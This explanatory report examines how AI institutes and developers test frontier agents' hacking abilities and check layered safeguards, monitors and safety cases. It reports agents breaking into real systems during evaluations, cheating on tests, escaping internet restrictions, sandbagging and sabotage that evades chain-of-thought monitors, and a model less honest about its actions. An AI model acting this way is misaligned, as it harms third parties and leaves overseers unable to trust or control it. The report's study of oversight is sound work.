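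Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can. Testers might rewrite the instructions, improve the tools or give the agent a better way to keep notes. AISI published a protocol for such experiments in July 2025. Testers need to find out what attackers could do with the model, and attackers may have months to refine their setup. If the testers' own setup is poor, they will underestimate the model, and they won't be able to tell from the score alone.

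An agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat the task. In its 2026 tests, AISI typically gave each recent model five attempts at a self-contained task and ten at a simulated network. Even ten attempts leave a lot of uncertainty about the true success rate.

Scoring is easiest when a task has one right answer. To pass a "capture the flag" challenge, the agent has to exploit a weakness in a computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

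AISI also converts scores into human working time. It estimated, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. These figures are easier to understand than percentages but less precise than they look. AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, so the figures for the strongest models depend heavily on those six.

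A good score can also mislead if the agent reached the answer by an unintended route. Testers therefore read the transcript, the step-by-step record of what the agent wrote and did. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Transcripts can also show that an agent failed because a machine was broken. They are often too long for anyone to read closely, so AISI has built software, including a tool called Transect, that helps its staff find the important passages and check their interpretation against the transcript.

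Finally, the testers tell the developer what they found. In July 2025 CAISI got early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer, which helped its staff understand how the system worked. They attacked the system after its release and found new vulnerabilities, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's own account. Outside evaluators also worked with OpenAI to fix flaws as they found them. In this case early access was useful mainly as preparation for testing the released product.

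### What different forms of access are good for

The questions testers can answer depend on what the developer lets them see.

| Form of access | Question it lets a tester answer |
|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Can a customer get harmful help from the product with its safeguards on? |
| Version without safeguards | What could the model do if the safeguards failed? |
| Raw chain of thought | What reasoning did the model write down before it acted? |
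| Internal documents | Do the developer's records of training, testing and monitoring support its public claims? |
| Weights | Can further training remove a safeguard, and what happens inside the model when it misbehaves? |

The chain of thought is the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. It can help testers tell an honest mistake from a deliberate breach of the rules, but it is not a complete record of what led to an action. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Finding nothing suspicious in Astra's raw chain of thought is therefore somewhat weaker evidence that it followed the rules than the same finding would be for Sol.

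Access to weights matters most for safeguards that someone might train away. In October 2026 AISI studied biological models with public weights and found that removing dangerous material from their training data worked well as a safeguard, but that the protection might not survive further training. A tester who could only query the models could not have checked this. Developers of closed models have strong reasons not to share their weights, and OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints and restricts access to them even within the company.

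### The Last Ones

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where testers measure an agent's hacking ability. AISI built ranges because its self-contained tasks test one skill at a time, while a real attack requires dozens of steps across many machines.

The Last Ones is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from initial exploration to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the simulation doesn't test whether the agent could break in from outside.

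In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Performance was still improving when the agents reached the token limit, so AISI expects that a higher limit would have produced better results.

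AISI's May results came from the newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer checkpoint also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. That range tests attacks on operational technology, the systems that run industrial equipment. The earlier checkpoint had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never properly attempted the industrial part. AISI was therefore right not to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems.

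These networks had no active defenders or defensive software, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining access.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, so developers don't have to train a model specifically for hacking to get these results. If so, testers need to check every strong general-purpose model, whatever its intended use.

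### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate corporate, management and research networks, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and automated security software on its machines. AISI deliberately planted no route to the goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

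To succeed, an agent had to submit the password hash for the main administrator account in the research network. A password hash is a scrambled form of a password that can itself be used to log in. AISI gave the agents no hints. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that AISI also gave the agents no internet access and separately monitored their actions to keep them within the test. These precautions had become more pressing since July, when AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real organisations.

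AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the median times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
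| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure problem. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run solved the range in 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its typical run took almost three times as long, but some headlines said that the model solved the range in five hours.

AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI was also surprised that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. It learned this from the agents' actions during the test, since the score records only whether they submitted the right hash.

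Both Astra models solved every completed run, so the range can no longer show which succeeds more often, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi's commentary on OpenAI's system card, notes that tests by the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The findings are compatible, since Irregular may have used tasks where speed mattered less.

### How the caveats limit the result

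AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the result measures what the models can do. To use those capabilities, a customer would first have to get past the safeguards or receive special access with fewer of them.

The network ran automated security software, but no person or AI system was there to investigate alerts or disconnect machines. The attack typically took 15 hours, so a good security team could have noticed it and stepped in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results gave no evidence that a model could "evade a capable security operations team", according to Infosecurity Magazine. He also warned that detecting an attack helps only if the defenders react in time, Diario TI reports.

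AISI also turned off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly on the simulated machines. These included Credential Guard, which isolates stored login secrets. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A company with the same network, all its protections on and current updates might have resisted the attack for longer or stopped it entirely. The absence of Credential Guard matters especially because the goal of the test was itself a login secret.

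The router error, a mistake in the settings, let the agents reach internal systems directly from their starting machine, although they still had no passwords. AISI had meant them to break into the outward-facing systems first, and it missed the mistake in its own review. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether Astra could get into the network from outside. AISI plans to fix the error and test from both outside and inside the network. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol probably still holds, assuming that Sol had the same advantage and failed anyway.

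The goal was also narrow. Recovering the administrator's credential is serious because it would give an attacker control of the Windows systems in the research network. But the agents didn't have to find valuable research, smuggle it out, or keep their access after someone noticed them. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. AISI acknowledges that most organisations rely on the cloud.

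Other conditions made the result an underestimate. The models could have done better with a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That floor applies only under the test's conditions, and the models might do worse against a real company with a security team.

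Haigh's reading of the test seems reasonable. He said it did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. Many real networks are worse protected than Zero Energy, even with its missing parts.

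### Which tests came before release?

AISI describes its April test of Mythos Preview as pre-deployment testing. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and gave it to selected organisations that month, so the test came before general release. AISI published its results after the announcement and only then received a newer checkpoint, when the selected organisations were already getting the model.

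AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI, and OpenAI released the model in mid-November. This is good evidence that AISI's early access had resumed in practice after the dispute with the White House.

It is less clear when AISI ran GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, and AISI's director has said that the institute tested it beforehand. But AISI says that Zero Energy "was solved the first time we used it", and Engadget credits that first success to GPT-6.2 Astra. If that is right, AISI ran GPT-6 Astra on the range in November at the earliest, two months after its release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Diario TI describes as a July model, had almost certainly been released by the time AISI tried it on the range.

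Only one of the three Zero Energy results is clearly a pre-release test. The other two are still useful for showing how quickly ability grew between models, but they could not have influenced the decision to launch those models.

### What the joint exercise taught testers

AISI has also worked with other governments on how to test agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those on hacking. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the European Commission also took part. The participants cared more about finding problems with the method than about ranking models, and didn't name the two models they tested as agents.

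For the fraud and leakage tests, the testers assembled 158 tasks in English and translated them into eight other languages. Suitable agent tests were scarce, so they adapted some questions written for chatbots. They turned questions that began "how can I do this" into instructions to do it, and supplied tools the agent could use.

The tools were fake, so an agent that tried to send money, for example, would not send any. This made the test safer but less realistic. In some of the original tests, another language model had generated each tool's response, so the same action could have different results on different runs. The participants wrote the tools by hand instead, to compare agents fairly across languages.

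They also had to decide what counts as safe behaviour, which depended on the task. If the user asks for a fake passport, the agent passes by refusing. If the user asks for something harmless but a file contains a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger, the agent should ignore the instruction, and it fails if it refuses the whole task. Counting refusals would therefore reward an agent that was too cautious to be useful.

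Separating safety from competence was also difficult. In tasks with vague or risky instructions, an agent could fail because it didn't know how to use its tools. Such a failure lowers its safety score, although a more competent agent might have gone on to do something worse. When a technical fault made a run impossible to judge, the participants marked it as not applicable.

Human annotators and two other language models judged the full record of each run, because an agent can carry out a harmful task and then claim in its final answer to have refused. The participants measured how often the human and model judges disagreed about whether the agent had passed. This is a sensible check, but the humans could see the models' verdicts while making their own. Some may have been swayed, which would make the measured disagreement lower than it would be between independent judges.

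A more basic problem in the hacking tests is that the test environment itself can be faulty. Seah and colleagues include separate analyses of differently worded prompts and of bugs in the virtual machines. The router in Zero Energy shows that even an experienced team can miss such faults. Developers make similar mistakes. On 22 September OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the original evaluation.

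### How much the public learns, and how long testers get

CAISI publishes very little about its tests of American models. Under its old name, it worked with the British AI Safety Institute to evaluate Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and the British institute published posts on both in late 2024. Most public information about CAISI's later work on ChatGPT Agent comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success.

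One recent exception is the joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which CAISI and AISI released in July 2026. They found that the model was behind the leading closed American models in hacking ability. Its weights are public, so the institutes didn't need the developer's permission to test it or a confidentiality agreement that might limit what they could say.

AISI publishes more. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 advanced systems, and its post on Zero Energy included faults as well as successes. But AISI still chooses which results to release, so outsiders can't tell how typical the published tests are.

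Few public figures on testing time exist apart from the 30-day maximum in Executive Order 14409. The clearest example is AISI's four days of testing in November, although AISI may have had GPT-6.2 Astra for longer. Twelve runs with a median of 15.4 hours come to roughly 185 hours, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days.

A slower model would have been harder to test in that time. GPT-6 Astra typically needed almost two days for one run, so a single failed run could have used up half the testing time. Testers may have to stop a slow agent before it finishes, which could make a capable model look weaker than it is. They would also have little time to repair a fault like the one in the router and rerun everything before the launch.

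## What are layered safeguards claimed to do, and can outsiders check them?

The safeguards that AISI disabled for Zero Energy affect what a customer could do with the Astra models. Developers rely on defence in depth, using several layers of protection so that one can catch what another misses. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers that "reduce dependence on any single safeguard".

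The layers have to deal with both people who misuse a model and models that take unauthorised actions by themselves. Some layers help with only one of these dangers. An identity check can keep a criminal away from a powerful hacking tool, but it can't stop a vetted engineer's agent from going beyond its job. A harmful action therefore usually meets fewer layers than the full list contains.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to find out why a website is slow, and the agent tries to log in to a supplier's server without authorisation. Several layers of safeguards could stop it.

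### Training to refuse and to stay within scope

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and to keep to the task. If this works, the agent never tries to log in. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra "our most aligned model to date". It also says, based on the company's own tests, that the model keeps to explicit limits much more reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol.

On OpenAI's set of hacking-related jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, a big improvement on Sol's 59%. But attackers can try more than once. Someone who drew ten requests at random from a large set like this would have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's training.

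OpenAI also tested whether Astra respects limits on its own actions. When an automated reviewer rejected an action, Astra never tried to get around the rejection. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI modelled this test on a failure it already wanted to prevent, the July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

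AISI's results were less favourable. In a range of scenarios similar to its own July incident, it found that Astra and other models took the same kind of unsanctioned actions as Anthropic's Mythos 5, The Indian Express reports. Both findings can be correct because the scenarios were different, but Astra's clean record in OpenAI's test doesn't extend to hacking tests in general. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know how many tests OpenAI ran and what they involved, and to run new tests that OpenAI had not seen.

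Refusing malicious requests and staying within scope are also separate skills. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as "much less likely than recent models to take hard-to-reverse actions" or overstep its boundaries. But according to Anthropic's system card, in agent tests without the extra safeguards used in production, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared and helped with legitimate security work at the highest rate.

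This layer can get weaker from one version to the next. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done and more willing to proceed without permission. OpenAI's own tests caught the problem before release, which is a point in favour of those tests. But the decline also means that good results for one version can't replace tests of the next.

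### Classifiers

Classifiers can block behavior that training fails to prevent. OpenAI runs them on Astra's conversations, and since GPT-5.6 some have used the model's internal activity as well as its text. Anthropic has added a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). In the example, this classifier could block the login command. Anthropic also sends most cybersecurity tasks to the older Opus 4.8, so a customer who asks a hacking question may get an answer from a different model than the one they chose.

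Anthropic's main claim about resistance to jailbreaks is that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak." It has also set a "temporarily wider safety margin" for Opus 5.5, which blocks more harmless requests while Anthropic works to reduce false alarms.

The claim about jailbreaks does not rule out less severe ones, and its strength depends on how hard people looked and what counts as critical. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, so for now two developers may mean different things by "critical."

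An outsider would need to know how Anthropic defines "critical", how much skilled effort went into the search, and how often the classifiers, at their current settings, miss harmful requests and block harmless ones. Both error rates matter, because a classifier that blocked everything would never miss a harmful request. The system card's agent tests can't supply these rates, because Anthropic ran them without its production safeguards.

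### Identity checks and tiered access

OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. For accounts it considers higher risk, it applies "a more conservative model-behavior boundary", so Astra refuses more of their requests. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity professionals and for biologists whose research its safeguards block.

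Outsiders can read the entry rules, but the rules don't show whether the checks keep the wrong people out. Judging that would require figures on how many applicants the company rejected and how many approved users it later suspended, along with evidence that it can detect stolen accounts. Someone who stole a vetted user's account would bypass the identity check and face classifiers that block less.

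### Sandboxes and permissions

A sandbox can prevent the login, whatever the model tries, by blocking the connection to the supplier's server. During training, OpenAI isolates its models inside virtual machines and cuts the whole computing cluster off from the internet. It then has teams of its strongest models try to escape. Even so, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident, in its November statement, that "we should not rely on sandboxing alone". In September, after OpenAI had already tightened its controls, another agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

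Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's new sandbox is open source and that security teams can audit it. This makes it the easiest layer to check, because an auditor can read the code without relying on Anthropic's account of it. But the code doesn't show how a customer has set up the sandbox. If the engineer gives the agent network access and the supplier's password, even a sound sandbox will allow the login.

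### Monitoring of actions and reasoning

OpenAI monitors Astra's chain of thought and actions to "rapidly detect and contain potentially misaligned actions". The monitor automatically stops activity that looks unauthorised. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) extends this to all use of Astra with tools outside the company. In its November statement, which covers its frontier models generally, OpenAI claims this only for "most internal and external deployment settings".

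OpenAI has also had to widen what it monitors. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff using a long-running model internally saw failures that pre-release tests had not captured. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole runs, which can catch a problem that no single step reveals, such as an agent that collects passwords over several hours and then uses them.

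OpenAI acknowledges that this layer has weaknesses. Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol had and is harder to monitor. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without getting caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks security rules less often than Sol.

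The weaknesses complicate one of those other tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have misbehaved half as often, but if the flags came from a monitor that reads the chain of thought, part of the drop could have come from Astra writing down less. Human reviewers could test this by checking a sample of the runs that received no flag.

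To measure the monitor itself, an outsider would plant known bad actions among ordinary ones and record how many the monitor caught, how quickly it caught them, and how often it raised a false alarm. Speed matters because some monitoring only reviews records after the agent has acted. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats this monitoring separately from measures that block an action. An alert an hour after the login would help the engineer clean up but would not keep the agent out of the supplier's server.

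OpenAI now wants progress across the industry to depend on this monitoring layer. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the company proposed limits on 30 November on how far AI can surpass human abilities, and said the first threshold should focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

### Human approval and response

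If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, users "may be asked to review the action before continuing". For businesses running Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops instead. Human approval is therefore a layer in some products but not in others, even with the same model and monitor.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its safeguards will sometimes flag legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. These false alarms could weaken human approval, because an engineer who has already dismissed ten that day may approve the supplier login without reading the request. To know whether approval works, an outsider would need to see how often users approve flagged actions and how many of those approved actions turn out to be harmful.

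OpenAI staff have 30 minutes to confirm that a security alert is a false alarm; otherwise, the company halts the flagged process, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. That is quick for a human investigation, but the rule seems to let the agent keep running in the meantime. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on Zero Energy took a little over five hours, so at that pace an agent could complete about a tenth of the attack in half an hour.

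### The arithmetic of layering

Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful actions, and their failures are independent, meaning a miss by one layer doesn't change the chance of a miss by another. The share that gets past all three is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%, or 10 out of every 10,000 harmful actions.

Now suppose that 2% of harmful actions get past all three layers for a shared reason, and that the layers fail independently on the other 98%. The share that gets through is 0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001), or about 2.1%. That is roughly 210 actions in 10,000, 21 times as many as before.

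Testing each layer separately would not reveal the difference. In the second case each layer misses slightly more than 10% overall, but if its other failures were a little rarer, it would miss exactly 10% and about 2.1% of actions would still get past all three. An outsider could then measure each layer perfectly, find 10% every time, and not know whether the combined figure was 0.1%, 2.1%, or even 10%, the worst case, in which all three layers miss exactly the same actions.

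Improving each layer doesn't necessarily help much either. If each layer's independent failure rate fell from 10% to 5%, the combined rate would drop from 0.1% to about 0.01% in the first case, but only from 2.1% to 2.0% in the second, because the shared 2% would remain. A fourth layer with the same weakness would not remove that 2%.

Independence is therefore the claim that most needs testing, and there are good reasons to doubt it. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by the same error that misled the model. Developers also use their own models as monitors, and models from one company may share blind spots. Attackers choose their methods deliberately, so once they find a shared weakness they will keep using it.

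A single mistake can also remove several layers at once. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking evaluations. The models were running without cyber safeguards, as is normal for such tests, and a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds that Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access. The error broke the models' isolation and made that information false while their classifiers were off.

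OpenAI says it evaluates whether its "combined protections" are sufficient at each stage, which is the right thing to evaluate. Outsiders could check the answer only if OpenAI showed, case by case, which layers caught each harmful action and which missed it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) trace the idea to industries where failures can kill people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as a way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

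The safety case format suits layered safeguards because the developer has to write down what the argument depends on. In the website example, the developer might claim that the agent rarely leaves its task, that the sandbox blocks most attempts when it does, and that the monitor catches most of the rest. The developer would also need to claim, with separate evidence, that these protections don't all fail in the same situations. A critic who doubted that last claim could accept the other three and still reject the conclusion.

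On 29 September OpenAI set out guidelines towards safety cases for training, based on alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include tamper-proof records of what agents did and a live monitor that alerts someone on call. The records would be especially useful to outsiders, who could investigate an incident without worrying that someone had edited the evidence.

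The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. They don't cover the use of models inside or outside the company. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Zvi wasn't sure the proposals would be enough, but thought fully carrying them out would be a huge improvement. By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

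Anthropic's August risk report already resembles a safety case in that it argues through numbered claims and ends its main argument with a list of limitations. Anthropic claims it is "very unlikely" that the model is severely misaligned across most situations without Anthropic having noticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from it only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The argument therefore depends much more on the model being aligned than on the safeguards catching it if it isn't. One listed limitation is that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

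A safety case also applies only to the use it describes. On 29 September, 26 days after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents powered by Astra, to the model's system card. An agent that runs all day has more chances to go wrong than one that answers a request and stops, so a safety case for the original product would need new evidence to cover dots.

For now, developers mostly judge their own arguments. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends which safeguards a model needs, company leadership accepts or rejects the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. In April 2025 OpenAI also planned to publish a report on the effectiveness of its safeguards with each new model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Outsiders could examine these reports, but OpenAI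 would still choose the evidence in them.

### What outside tests add

Outside tests of safeguards are most useful when they report how much effort the testers needed, because that effort indicates which attackers the safeguards would stop. AISI's red team spent six hours getting hacking tips out of an OpenAI chatbot. That much work would put off a casual user but not a criminal gang. The six-hour figure applies only to the safeguards AISI tested, and OpenAI says it has strengthened its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026.

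Testers' findings do lead to changes, as with the flaws OpenAI fixed in ChatGPT Agent. For Astra, the company reran the jailbreaks from earlier testing to make sure they no longer worked, and searched for new ones. Rerunning old attacks provides good evidence that a particular flaw is still fixed but little evidence about attacks nobody has tried yet, so new outside tests are still necessary after a fix.

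In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in hacking evaluations. Those incidents were evidence of how the models behave with safeguards off, so they could justify less confidence in the models, but they didn't show whether the production safeguards worked.

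Anthropic also says that two external organisations, METR and Frontier Design, evaluated Opus 5.5 before release. Their involvement is a good sign, but it is evidence about the classifiers only if the evaluators tested them.

### Would Anthropic have caught the behaviour AISI saw?

In July 2026 AISI discovered that Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during a hacking test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that this happened in nine of 43 runs. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

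AISI's test can't show whether this is true. AISI ran the model outside Anthropic's internal systems, with internet access on and the cyber safeguards of Anthropic's general-release models off. Anthropic's internal monitors therefore had no chance to detect or miss the behaviour. The nine runs are strong evidence of what Mythos 5 tends to do under those conditions, but they are not evidence that the monitors work or that they fail.

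Anthropic has acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. The broader claim can still hold, since another monitor could have caught the behaviour, but it depends on at least one other monitor not sharing the same weakness.

Anthropic's other incidents provide some indirect evidence. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic found three of the four break-ins only through a review it began after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Its first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that included the fourth break-in, which dated from January. Anthropic discovered that one in August while gathering transcripts for METR. These delays count against the claim if "internal systems" means everything Anthropic runs.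 They may not if it means only the monitoring of staff's everyday use of Claude, because the incidents happened in evaluations that a partner had built.

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging evidence that Anthropic can find such behaviour when it searches for it, but it doesn't show that an alarm would have gone off at the time.

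OpenAI has similarly claimed that the production safeguards it had in July would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It bases this on "retrospective testing", which an outsider could at least repeat with the same records and the same version of the safeguards.

Anthropic's claim could be tested in the same way. An outside evaluator could replay the records of all 43 runs through the monitors as they were in July, before Anthropic could adjust them in response to the incident. The evaluator would note which monitors raised an alarm, at which step, and whether that was before the first harmful action. The 34 runs without unsanctioned actions would show how often the monitors raise false alarms.

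A replay can't show whether anyone would have responded in time. To test that, the evaluator would have to plant harmless imitations of the behaviour in Anthropic's live internal systems, without warning the staff on duty, and time the response. Some of the imitations should differ from the original nine runs, because Anthropic has studied those closely and could have tuned its monitors to recognise them. If the monitors caught most of the new ones within minutes, the claim would be well supported for Anthropic's internal use, but not for a customer's agent that runs under different monitoring.

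## How much can a clean test record rule out?

Suppose an agent does nothing harmful in 300 test runs. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that one run is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An agent that fails 1% of the time would therefore have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 runs without a failure.

By convention, statisticians rule out a failure rate if it would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains possible:

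p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 runs, this is close to 3/n, so people call it the rule of three. Drug researchers use it when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that seeing no cases doesn't show that the drug never causes the side effect.

A small upper bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures once people use the agent widely. The last column below assumes a million runs a day.

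| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate still possible | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are worst cases. An agent with 300 clean runs might fail 10,000 times a day or never, and we can't tell which from the record alone.

GPT-6 Astra never cheated on OpenAI's very hard or impossible hacking tasks, but how much this rules out depends on the number of runs. If OpenAI ran 50 tests, the true cheating rate could still be almost 6%. If it ran 5,000, the limit would be about 0.06%. Even ten clean tests would be good evidence that Astra cheats less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which tried to cheat in 56% of the tests it was given. Showing that one model fails less often than another takes far fewer runs than showing that a failure is rare.

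### Small samples

The same reasoning gives a range when a test has some successes and some failures. Mythos Preview finished AISI's simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% range for its success rate of about 7% to 65%. The bottom of the range is the rate at which three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time, and the top is the rate at which three or fewer would happen that rarely.

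The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 26% to 88%. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. So these attempts are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, though it also solved a second range that the earlier one failed.

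A perfect score also leaves the true success rate uncertain. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on Zero Energy, but its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%. More runs narrow the range, but slowly when the event is rare. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give a range of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the true failure rate, so the highest plausible rate is still almost four times the lowest.

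### How easily a test can miss a rare failure

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in July 2026 and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one incident. A tester would need about 141,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

Counting runs instead of incidents raises the chance from 2% to about 4%, because the three incidents involved six runs, four of which attacked the same company. The choice of denominator changes the result much more. Anthropic's later search covered about 481 million transcripts, many from work unrelated to hacking, and the known incidents involved seven runs in all. At that rate, a 1,000-run test would have about a 0.0015% chance of including such a run.

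None of these figures estimates how often Claude would do this for a customer. The incidents occurred in hacking tests that ran without the usual safeguards, and they depended on a misconfigured internet connection.

An average can also hide a high failure rate under particular conditions. Anthropic later built simulated hacking tasks that had no solution within the permitted scope, and Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 33%. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably inflated, because an automated auditor tried to draw out bad behaviour. In the harmful runs, the models' output also included the correct judgment that the situation was fake in some way.

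Suppose, though, that such a situation arose in one of every 10,000 ordinary tasks, and that the agent failed in 82% of those cases. A random sample of 1,000 tasks would have about an 8% chance of revealing a failure. A tester who thought to build the situation would probably see a failure on the first attempt. Anthropic's pre-release tests had never combined mixed signs of simulation and reality with a task that had no permitted solution, and their results did not indicate misbehaviour this severe.

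### What breaks the calculation

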